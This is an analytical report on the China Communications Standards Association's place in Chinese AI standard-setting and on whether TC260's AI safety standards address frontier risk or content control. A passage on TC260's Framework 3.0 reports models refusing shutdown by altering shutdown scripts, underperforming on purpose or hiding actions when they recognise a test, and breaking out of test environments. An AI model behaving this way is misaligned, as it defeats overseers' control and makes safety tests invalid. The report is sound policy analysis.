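# The China Communications Standards Association in Chinese AI safety governance, as outside analysts see it

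## What CCSA is and how it makes AI standards

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is a Chinese non-profit membership body that drafts technical standards, which are written specifications of how a product should work or be tested. Chinese companies and research institutes founded it in 2002. Most of its work concerns networks, phones and data centres, but it also writes standards for AI systems, including large models (the usual Chinese term for AI models with very many parameters).

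Chinese regulators use standards to fill in the details of general rules. A regulation may require providers to label AI-generated content, for example, and a standard then sets out where the label goes and what data it carries. A standard's relevance to AI safety depends on how far it deals with frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It may instead serve industrial policy or content control, which keeps politically or legally forbidden material out of training data and outputs. Several Chinese bodies write AI standards, often with the same people involved.

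### The association and the ministry

Until 1997 the Chinese government planned, funded, drafted and published telecommunications standards, with state research institutes in the lead. Zhao (2018), a set of CCSA's own course slides titled *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*, presents the association as a step towards a market economy, in which companies would do most of the work and the government would play "a guiding role". Only organisations can be members. In 2017 manufacturers made up about 75% of members, research institutes 9%, internet companies 7%, universities 4% and telecoms operators under 3%, though the mix may well have changed since.

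The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates Chinese telecommunications, guides CCSA fairly closely and approves its industry-level work. *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015) describes CCSA as the sole organization in charge of standardization in that industry. MIIT and CCSA also share people through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an MIIT think tank that tests AI systems. Wang Zhiqin, a vice-chair of CCSA and head of its wireless committee, is also a vice-president of CAICT, according to CCSA's March bulletin (2025).

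Foreign companies can take part in CCSA's drafting work through their Chinese subsidiaries. The drafting group for a late-2024 project on the electronic display of network-access permits for telecoms devices includes the Chinese subsidiaries of Apple, Qualcomm and Samsung.

### Three tiers of standard

Chinese standards come in tiers, and the prefix on a document's number shows the tier. A national standard carries GB if it is mandatory and GB/T if it is voluntary. An industry standard carries a code for its sector, such as YD for communications, SJ for electronics or YB for steel. An association standard from CCSA carries T/CCSA. The T in GB/T and YD/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", while the first T in T/CCSA stands for *tuanti*, "group". Local governments and individual companies also issue standards, but those matter little here.

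| Tier | Prefix | Who approves it | Mandatory? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | GB | National standards authority | Yes | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
| National | GB/T | National standards authority | No | GB/T 45288.1-2025, general requirements for large models |
| Industry (communications) | YD/T | MIIT | No | Benchmark tests for embodied AI, 2026 |
| Association | T/CCSA | CCSA | No | T/CCSA 540-2024, robustness of AI biometrics |

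The "mandatory" column reflects a reform that began in 2015. Before the reform, ministries and local governments could issue their own mandatory standards. Under the new system, as Zhao describes it, only national standards can be mandatory. The reform also created the association tier, and in July 2015 the national authority chose 39 organisations, including CCSA, to try it out.

Standards that CCSA approves on its own authority are therefore voluntary, as are communications industry standards. In its August bulletin, CCSA (2024) summarised rules from the market regulator that also bar industry standards from setting licensing, certification or registration requirements, or specifying who supervises whom. An industry standard on AI can therefore describe a test but cannot make passing it a condition of doing business.

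Voluntary standards can still influence companies, since customers may ask for proof of conformity. The same bulletin reports that CCSA authorised a CAICT institute to verify whether companies meet an association standard on running databases, and that a CCSA official presented the first certificate in July 2024.

### From proposal to publication

For industry standards, CCSA draws up an annual list of projects, which the ministry examines and approves. CCSA then prepares the drafts, and the ministry approves and publishes the final texts.

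A planned standard on protecting personal information in AI models inside mobile apps shows how the first half works. It is item 126 in MIIT's *2024年第十四批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2024), that year's fourteenth batch of planned industry standards, which the ministry put out for comment in December 2024. The drafters are Xi'an Jiaotong University, the fintech company Ant Group, CAICT and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. CCSA is the responsible technical body, and a bureau of the ministry oversees the project. MIIT marked the standard as voluntary and allowed 24 months for the work, so it would be finished around the end of 2026 at the earliest.

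The drafters then write the standard, and a CCSA working group reviews it. The August 2024 bulletin gives dates for a related standard, on 5G core networks that accept satellite connections. China Telecom, CAICT and two other organisations proposed it in April 2023. The working group, which covers both mobile core networks and AI applications, passed the draft fifteen months later, on 9 July 2024. MIIT must then approve the text, and it issues the finished standard by public announcement, as it did with YD/T 6114-2024, an industrial network standard drafted by CAICT and 16 other organisations.

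One AI standard that has completed the process is the benchmark for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a robot or other physical body. It took a slightly different route, through one of the ministry's own committees, described below. Work began in 2024, judging by its project number, 2024-1328T-YD. On 31 December 2025 the committee announced that the text was final and close to publication, according to *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* by SESEC, a project co-funded by the European Commission and European standards bodies that reports on standardization in China. CAICT and more than 40 other organisations drafted the standard, which was published in April 2026 and took effect on 1 June, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026).

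The ministry has no role in association standards. A technical management committee inside CCSA reviews the text, and CCSA approves and publishes it. On 3 July 2024 CCSA approved 40 association standards in a single notice (CCSA 2024), more than the 26 it published in all of 2017. Thirteen of the 40 concern online advertising and marketing, and CCSA issued those jointly with the China Advertising Association. Only one of the 40, a guide to judging how robust AI-based biometric recognition is (T/CCSA 540-2024), has AI in its title. The standards are not binding, and the notice only "recommends" that organisations use them.

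CCSA also drafts some national standards, but the national authority makes the final decision on them. Many national AI standards come from other bodies. For instance, a national AI subcommittee (SAC/TC28/SC42), whose secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, produced the GB/T series on large models.

### CCSA/TC602 and the ministry's own AI committee

CCSA has had a committee for AI, the AI Technology and Standards Promotion Committee (CCSA/TC602), since March 2018. It has 14 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). About half deal with the technology, such as data and labelling, computing infrastructure, model platforms, and embodied AI and humanoid robots. Most of the others each cover one industry, such as finance, energy, cars, tourism or medicine. One, working group 7, covers safety governance and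 ethics.

SESEC describes TC602's job as "pre-research on standards" and building links between industries. This means much of its work comes before the formal drafting of a standard, when it finds out what an industry needs and gets the companies to agree that they need it.

TC602 had no counterpart at the ministry until 2024. On 1 July of that year, MIIT published a plan to found its own AI standardization committee, now known as MIIT/TC1. The committee first met on 27 December and adopted a charter and drafting procedures, as Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reported. According to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024), its task is to write and revise industry standards for AI, and it is the first committee of this kind that MIIT has set up. Its 41 members include people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according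 to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024).

MIIT's founding plan for its AI standardization technical committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, proposed placing the secretariat at CAICT. SESEC's September 2025 overview lists CAICT as the secretariat, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, as the committee's executive vice-chair, and the head of CAICT's AI institute, Wei Kai, as secretary-general.

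CAICT's role in TC602 is less clear. SESEC's profile of TC602 lists the working groups but no host organisation, so it does not show whether CAICT runs this secretariat too. CAICT also influences CCSA's AI work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with more than 1,300 members, which it leads. SESEC's *Standardization in AIIA* (2025) records that the alliance has started standards projects on AI for scientific research under CCSA.

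CCSA's TC602 and MIIT/TC1 cover much the same ground, and on 17 and 18 July 2025 they held their meetings together in a joint "Standards Week". CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, who is also an adviser to MIIT/TC1, said there that the two had achieved "coordinated preliminary review of standards and a clear division of responsibilities". Preliminary review presumably means that the two committees look at a proposal together before it enters the formal procedure. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025) outlines the division: TC602 contributes its contacts across industries and its early-stage research, while MIIT/TC1 is responsible for formulating and revising the industry standards. The account is based on a WeChat post, reads like an official write-up, and leaves out which committee prevails when they disagree.

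The ministry's project lists are better evidence, because they assign each standard to a named body. Of the 64 projects for CCSA in the December 2024 batch, two have AI in the title, the one on personal information in apps and one on pooling AI capabilities in industrial networks. A batch three months later, MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), consists of 51 projects, all voluntary and all on AI or humanoid robots. Of these, 32 carry the communications code YD, which CCSA's own industry standards also carry. MIIT assigned all 32 to MIIT/TC1 and none to CCSA. CAICT is a main drafter of all 27 that concern AI rather than robots.

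The ministry appears to have moved general AI industry standards to its own committee, MIIT/TC1, though the evidence is only two batches of projects, and the December projects are more closely tied to telecommunications than most of the March ones. That would leave CCSA with early-stage research through TC602, association standards that it can approve itself, and industry standards for AI related to networks, phones and apps. By 30 December 2025, MIIT/TC1 had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 standards had passed review in its working groups. That month the ministry divided the field further by setting up a separate committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI, MIIT/TC8, as 杨 (2026) reported in *China Electronics News*.

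### TC260 and the internet regulator

Many of the Chinese AI safety standards known abroad come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, rather than from CCSA or MIIT. TC260 writes the standards that support the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates internet content and is the leading regulator of AI. It wrote both the mandatory labelling standard in the table above and the voluntary national standard on "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. MIIT and CAC do coordinate at the top. MIIT issued its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the official guide to how China should develop AI standards, jointly with CAC's party-side office and other bodies.

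### What "anquan" means in a title

In English, safety is roughly about accidents and unintended harm, and security is about attackers. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose, and they don't always choose the same way. SESEC's overview describes TC602's focus as "security governance" in one line and lists a TC602 working group on "safety governance" in another.

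*Anquan* also has meanings beyond those two. Four CCSA projects in the December 2024 batch have the word in their titles. In the standard on AI models in apps, it refers to the protection of personal information. Another project is a test method for companies' network cameras, which MIIT placed under its cybersecurity bureau, so *anquan* there evidently means protection against hacking. A third is a test method for grading the *anquan* of smart-home devices, and it is unclear from the title alone whether that means protection against hacking, electrical faults or both. The last is a design guide for power supply between phones and external devices, where *anquan* means electrical safety.

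The meaning of *anquan* is ambiguous in AI documents too, and broader headings make it more so. The founding plan for MIIT/TC1 uses a single heading, "*anquan* governance", for the identification and prevention of AI risks, technology ethics, data security and information security. A standard under that heading could cover models that resist human control, or password storage. SESEC interprets the aim of the rules and standards for generative AI services as the safety of the generated content, which also includes content control.

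An English title such as "AI security requirements" or "AI safety assessment" reveals little about whether a standard covers frontier risk, because the translator may have chosen "security" or "safety" with no particular risk in mind. The scope clause and the list of test items are much better guides. Where only a title is public, knowing the supervising bureau and the drafters at least narrows the possibilities.

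## How outside analysts describe CCSA's place

Outside analysts write far more about TC260 and CAICT than about CCSA. Some of their overviews of Chinese AI standard-setting leave CCSA out. Whether an overview lists it depends a lot on the intended readers and the Chinese sources used.

### An overview for European industry

SESEC reports on Chinese standardization, promotes European standards in China and, in its own words, undertakes "technical lobbying". It has good reason to list as many committees as it can, because any committee whose standards affect a product could matter to a European company. In its September 2025 overview, a set of webinar slides, SESEC sorted the committees into three types.

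| Type | Bodies listed |
|---|---|
| I. Dedicated AI standards organisations | The national AI Standardization General Group, which coordinates the field; the national AI subcommittee (TC28/SC42); MIIT/TC1 |
| II. Bodies "with specific focus" | TC260's working group on emerging technology; a national working group on intelligent computing; CCSA/TC602; AIIA; AITISA, another industry alliance |
| III. Committees for industrial applications | Committees for household appliances, intelligent transport, connected vehicles, residential communities, medical devices and others |

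SESEC gives no criteria for the types, and its placement of TC602 in the second, "specific focus", is a little odd. The label fits TC260's group, which deals only with security, but TC602 deals with AI in general, from data labelling to tourism, much as TC28/SC42 does. The most likely reason is formal status, since TC28/SC42 and MIIT/TC1 write official standards and TC602 mostly does preparatory work for them. In April 2026 TC602's vice-chair, Nan Xinsheng, described the committee as a "dedicated pre-standardization body for AI", according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). The types are not a ranking, since TC260 is also in the second.

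The slides give less detail on TC602 than on the other two committees. They give publication counts for TC28/SC42 and list, by number, six national standards on AI safety governance from TC260. For TC602, they list the working groups but no standards. SESEC's summary also calls TC260 the organisation "responsible for AI security/safety standards development", even though TC602 has its own working group on safety governance.

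### A survey for AI safety institutes

The US and UK governments set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, largely to test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey, looks for Chinese institutions that do similar work and that the two institutes might want to talk to. Its purpose is much narrower than SESEC's.

The survey drew on three searches. The first covered a few English-language sources on Chinese AI governance: the publications of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety; a series by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment; and a book chapter by Angela Zhang. The second, in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, combined "AI safety" (人工智能安全) with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. The third was similar but covered Chinese government websites.

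To be included, an institution had to work on technical research, standards or cooperation, as the US and UK institutes do. If this was only a small part of its work, it was expected to show more than one sign of engagement, such as several publications. It also had to be part of the Chinese government or closely linked to it.

The paper identifies five institutions as the most promising counterparts, including CAICT for evaluations and TC260 for standards. Its section on standards groups covers TC260, TC28/SC42 and the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), which publishes its own standards, as CCSA does. CCSA does not appear in that section or in the summary of all the potential counterparts identified.

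### The white papers behind the survey

The list of three standards groups comes from a May 2023 white paper that the survey attributes to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under MIIT. According to the survey, the white paper names them as the key organisations with published standards specifically on AI safety.

The document is almost certainly *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (姚, 上官 and colleagues, 2023), in which a TC260 working group reviewed the field that month, with CESI first among 20 contributing institutions. It splits the Chinese standards between two tables. The first, headed "AI *anquan* standards", lists two from TC260, one from TC28/SC42 and one from CESA, which are the survey's three groups. The second, for "*anquan* standards directly related to AI", has 29 entries, five of them from CCSA. Four of the five concern face recognition, and the fifth sets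 security requirements for platforms on which developers build AI.

The white paper does include CCSA, one table further down. The survey cites that second table elsewhere for its biometrics standards, so it was probably written with knowledge of the CCSA entries, following the white paper's classification of AI safety standards.

姚 and colleagues don't explain how they divided the standards between the two tables. The first table seems to be for standards on AI in general and the second for particular uses, such as face recognition or cars. But CCSA's item on development platforms, in the second table, looks about as general as TC260's framework for AI computing platforms, in the first. The division wasn't by stage of completion, because CESA's was the only one of the first four standards that had been published.

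The Mandarin searches may not have helped either, because none of CCSA's five titles contains 人工智能安全 as an unbroken phrase, and an exact search for it would miss them all.

The survey's criteria would not obviously have ruled out CCSA. MIIT guides CCSA closely, which should satisfy the criterion of government links, and the survey included CESA on the basis of one published standard on managing AI risk and a similar draft. A closer look might still have excluded CCSA, because its work on face recognition security differs greatly from what the US and UK institutes do. The survey did not strongly recommend even TC28/SC42 or CESA, because too little of their work overlapped with the institutes'.

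The source's authorship also matters, because a reader could suspect CESI of favouring its own committees. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a news item from the American National Standards Institute, reports that CESI hosts the secretariats of both TC260 and TC28/SC42. These are two of the three groups in the survey. CAICT, which has close ties to CCSA, is not among the 20 institutions behind the white paper.

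The earlier white papers only partly support that suspicion. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) has headings for five national committees and none for CCSA. The 2021 edition covers the same five in its section on domestic bodies and adds a table of 15 association standards, seven with CESA's code and none with CCSA's. CAICT contributed to that edition, so CCSA's omission can't be entirely due to CAICT's absence. A simpler explanation is that these overviews concentrate on national standards, while most of CCSA's work is on industry and association standards.

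One white paper in the series, TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), discusses CCSA in a paragraph under "Other standardization organizations". It mentions CCSA's work on smart homes and vehicle electronics, and projects on the security of AI service platforms and of face recognition on phones. TC260 judged this work to be "mainly focused on AI in specific application scenarios".

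TC260 described its own standards in much the same way, as mainly about applications such as biometrics and smart homes, and acknowledged that it had no official security standard for "AI itself". By 2023 TC260 had two general standards in draft, and mentions of CCSA had moved from the main text to the appendix.

### Mentions of CCSA in policy research

The 2019 white paper also contains the only mention of CCSA found in the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that translates Chinese policy documents. CSET published the paper in English in 2020, but the judgement on CCSA is TC260's rather than CSET's. CSET's later collection, *Translation Snapshot*, includes TC260's requirements for generative AI and the government's 2024 guidelines on AI standards.

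Web searches find no mention of CCSA in the work of Concordia AI, Carnegie or DigiChina, a Stanford project that analyzes and translates Chinese technology policy. One might expect it to appear in works such as Concordia's newsletter and its 2026 report *State of AI Safety in China*, Carnegie's 2025 papers, and DigiChina's articles on AI standards from 2018. Web searches easily miss passing references in long reports, so these works may well mention CCSA, but a search would probably have found a section devoted to it.

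These analysts do write about other standards bodies:

- **Carnegie.** In a commentary on TC260's framework for AI risks, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described TC260 as "charged with formulating many technical AI standards in China". The commentary is meant to help readers anticipate future Chinese standards and regulations, which makes TC260 the natural subject. Another Carnegie paper that year, by Carnegie Endowment (2025), deals with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.
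- **Concordia AI.** Concordia's newsletter reports on TC260's plans. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, for example, mentions that TC260 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. The newsletter also gives CAICT "a central role in national AI standard-setting" in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The headlines and subtitles from May to October 2026 on the front page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include TC260 once and CCSA never.
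- **DigiChina.** Ding (2018), in *Translation*, put excerpts from CESI's 2018 white paper into English. A companion article by Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, is about how the Chinese government and companies hope to shape AI governance through standards.

The analysts rely on one another and on the same Chinese documents, so each one's failure to mention CCSA is not independent evidence that it is unimportant. CSET and DigiChina both translated CESI's 2018 white paper, which has no chapter on CCSA. That omission may have influenced several of these English-language accounts. The survey of AI safety institute counterparts began with Concordia's and Carnegie's publications and took its list of standards groups from a white paper by CESI and TC260.

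### Two explanations for the low profile

Analysts of AI safety may say little about CCSA because it matters little to safety policy. The best argument for this is that CCSA's AI standards are voluntary, and none of these analysts reports a case in which a regulator relies on one to decide whether a model can be released. By contrast, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains that companies need a CAC review before they can offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and that a TC260 document sets out the tests they have to run.

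SESEC's overview also names TC260 as the body for AI safety. This evidence is harder to dismiss because SESEC knows CCSA well and has no special interest in frontier risk. CCSA also seems to be missing from the newest safety group, which appears to be a TC260 working group on AI safety. None of the group's five leaders represents CCSA. In spring 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the chair comes from Shanghai AI Lab and the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre.

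The other possibility is that CCSA has more influence than analysts recognize, because CAICT and MIIT get the credit. SESEC reported that TC602 invited papers on possible future standards in April 2026, and that the mature ones are to become either CCSA association standards or material for MIIT/TC1's industry standards. An idea that CCSA's members worked out could then become an MIIT/TC1 standard with CAICT as a main drafter, and an analyst who started from the finished text would have little reason to mention CCSA.

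CAICT also presents some of CCSA's work as its own achievement. *AI and Big Data standards* (Zhang 2019), a set of CAICT slides, introduces CCSA's big-data committee, TC601, under a heading about CAICT "leading the establishment" of a big-data standards organisation. Readers could easily mistake the committee for a CAICT project, though the slides don't establish who runs its sister committee, TC602.

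But analysts may be right to credit CAICT. If its staff think of a standard, write it and steer it through the meetings, CCSA provides only a procedure and a way to reach members. The second explanation holds only if CCSA's other members change the drafts, block some of them, or bring in topics that CAICT wouldn't have chosen.

Both explanations can be true. CCSA could have real influence on AI standards for industry, with analysts crediting that influence to CAICT, but hardly any on safety. This is the most plausible reading for now, because the route through TC602 is well documented but nobody has pointed to a safety standard that went through it.

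Better evidence could in principle come from tracing the 23 industry standards that MIIT/TC1 had issued by April 2026, which are few enough to check one by one. The second explanation would be much stronger if several of them, especially any on safety governance, began as papers in TC602 and were changed there at the request of members other than CAICT. It would be much weaker if TC602 left CAICT's drafts unchanged or never handled the drafts at all. The minutes of TC602's working group on safety governance would help show which happened, as would successive drafts that name who proposed each change.

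Another way to test whether CCSA matters is to check whether other bodies require conformity with its AI safety standards. Such a requirement in a CAC regulation, a TC260 standard or a large state buyer's tender would be strong evidence that it does. A thorough search that found no such requirement would be much better evidence that CCSA doesn't matter than the silence of English-language analysts is.

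## Whether China's AI safety standards address frontier risk or content control

Analysts who ask whether Chinese AI standards address frontier risk mostly look at TC260, and sometimes at MIIT/TC1. CCSA issued none of the documents they discuss, so their conclusions don't apply to it. The analysts disagree, partly because some documents are more binding than others. A document can name a risk, announce a plan for a standard on it, or require companies to test for it, and only a required test directly affects which models companies can release.

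### The 31 risks in the national standard

TC260's main standard on generative AI is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025). It was issued on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as public chatbots. It lists 31 risks in five categories, and the tests focus more on some categories than others.

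| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 20 | None |
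| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 | None |

The keywords are for screening, and a provider needs at least 10,000 of them, updated weekly.

The standard is formally voluntary, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* calls it a de facto requirement because providers must submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they register with the regulator. However, providers assess themselves, and in a December 2025 overview of its translations, CSET (2025) questioned how closely companies would follow the rules as they rush to develop new models. Both views could be right, since a company can submit a complete file and still apply the rules loosely after launch.

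### One test, step by step

To test a model's answers, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language and medium the service offers. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and has people check the answers. It also draws at least 1,000 for automatic checking with keywords or a classifier. In each check, at least 90% of the answers have to be free of all 31 risks.

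The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern separatism. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%.

A stricter test covers questions that the model should refuse. The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The bank needs to cover only the first two categories, with at least 20 questions on each risk. A model could still pass while failing every question on one risk, because with the minimum numbers, about 12 questions on that risk would be drawn and the model is allowed 15 misses.

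Another test keeps providers from blocking political topics outright. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

If TC260 added a frontier risk such as biological weapons as its 32nd risk, with the minimum of 20 questions, about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all ten would lose one percentage point. Averaging across risks suits common and fairly minor harms, but a risk where one useful answer could contribute to a disaster would need its own pass mark, close to 100%.

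Instructions for making a nerve agent might well count as a failure under the standard's categories for terrorism or harm to health, but providers do not have to test whether a model will give them. The standard requires checks for backdoors, code audits and monitoring for malicious inputs, which are ordinary cybersecurity measures. It has no test of whether a model can deceive its overseers or act against their instructions.

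### The case for reading the standards as content control

CSET sees TC260's standards as a response to the leadership's worry that AI will produce "content that the Communist Party finds objectionable". It considered this the main purpose of the basic requirements, but it was assessing the May 2024 draft because it was still translating the final version. CSET also complained that China's standards body often withheld the full text of new standards for months.

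The final text supports CSET's reading. It groups 29 of the 31 risks as "illegal and unhealthy information", all except the two about inaccurate and useless answers. Not all of these risks are political. CSET's examples of objectionable content include bullying and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, and companies elsewhere filter for several of the same things. But the standard gives most weight to the category that contains the political risks, which has the most keywords per risk and ties with discrimination for the most questions.

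In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, accepted that the standards protect users to some extent but argued that they "prioritize the political security of the regime". The evidence includes sample test questions that were partly written by an important body in the drafting process and marketed as a supplement to the standard. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The questions are not part of the standard, so they are better evidence of how one drafter interpreted it than of what CAC requires.

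Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with official ones and remarks about national unity. One question to three models is a tiny sample, but the answers are what one would expect if the companies take the political part of the standard seriously.

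### The clause on long-term risks

The national standard grew out of a technical document from 29 February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document did mention frontier risk in its general provisions, where TC260 told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks that generative AI may pose". TC260 also told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

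Companies were supposed to follow the document containing the clause when they registered, but the clause came with no test, threshold or definition, so a company probably could not have failed it.

The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause on deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, and Concordia AI found that the final version did not restore it. The final text does not mention any of these risks, and it also lacks the entire chapter of general provisions.

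One possible reason is the format. An appendix to the national standard gives a way to check its requirements and an expected result, and an instruction to "pay close attention" would be hard to check that way. TC260 may also have decided to cover the subject elsewhere. In September 2024, four months after the draft, it published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". The timing makes it less likely that TC260 had lost interest, though it had moved the subject to a document without tests.

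### Misuse and loss of control in TC260's frameworks

TC260 has revised the framework every September since. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 says much more about catastrophic risk than the first version. It warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of training data. For loss of control, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. But Sheehan and Singer call its countermeasures against the misuse of open-source models "unsatisfying", because they amount to more assessment of how flaws spread from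 one model to others.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the frameworks' main audience was domestic, although some details could suggest diplomacy. The first two versions came with official English translations, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's own cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The second argument is weaker than it looks for frontier risk, because the finished standards they mention concern the labelling of AI-generated content.

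TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, again at the cybersecurity week and under CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). It makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

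Its account of misbehaving models is unusually concrete. One box describes reports of models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. It also covers models that performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, once they recognised a test. Some broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour puts the validity of safety tests in doubt. On misuse, it warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.

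Frontier risk is still only one concern among many in version 3.0. Its section on risks also covers foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software, and its principles call innovation the first priority. The framework isn't binding, but in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. If regulators use it that way, it could affect companies before any standard on the subject exists.

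### Plans for standards

TC260 has also planned standards on some of these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a draft map of 24 current and future standards that TC260 published in January 2025. The map includes planned standards on loss of control, alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). One item was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

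TC260 then made some progress. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. In March 2026 it set up a separate AI safety working group, WG9, to take over work from an emerging technologies group that also handled quantum computing and other subjects. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting, Concordia AI reported. The group's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards, and Concordia expected it to revise the 2025 map as one of its first tasks.

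The priorities TC260 published that April are more modest than Zhou's speech. They are risk grading for AI applications, companies' safety capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Agents and guardrails are the closest to frontier risk, but a standard on guardrails could deal either with loss of control, as the 2025 map proposed, or mostly with filters for forbidden content.

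A week after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that these guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks.

On 27 March 2025, MIIT/TC1 released a draft guide to the AI safety and governance standards it planned to complete within two to three years. Concordia AI linked the planned standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification, agent safety, and risk governance to frontier safety. That is a generous reading, because a bank that wants to explain its credit decisions also needs interpretability, and a scheme for classifying risks could leave out the severe ones. MIIT/TC1's standards would also be voluntary unless a regulator chose to rely on them, as CAC does with TC260's.

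### How far each document goes

| Document | Highest level on frontier risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's technical document, February 2024 | Naming a risk | One clause on deception, self-replication, malware and weapons |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | None | Tests for 31 other risks |
| TC260's frameworks 1.0 to 3.0, 2024 to 2026 | Naming a risk | Non-binding discussion, with suggested countermeasures |
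| TC260's draft map of standards, January 2025 | Planning a standard | Loss of control, alignment, agents, guardrails |
| TC260's priorities, April 2026 | Planning a standard | Agents and guardrails, scope still unclear |
| MIIT/TC1's draft guide, March 2025 | Planning a standard | Interpretability, risk classification, agents |

None of these documents requires testing for frontier risks. The China Media Project looks mainly at required tests and finds political control, while Carnegie and Concordia find growing concern about severe risks in frameworks and plans. These findings are compatible, and Sheehan and Singer themselves expect content control to remain the top priority.

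But the China Media Project goes further and disputes their reading of an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. Singer took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risks. Colville replies that ten of the 17 companies also contributed to TC260's standards, so "AI safety" in the pledge probably has the same political meaning.

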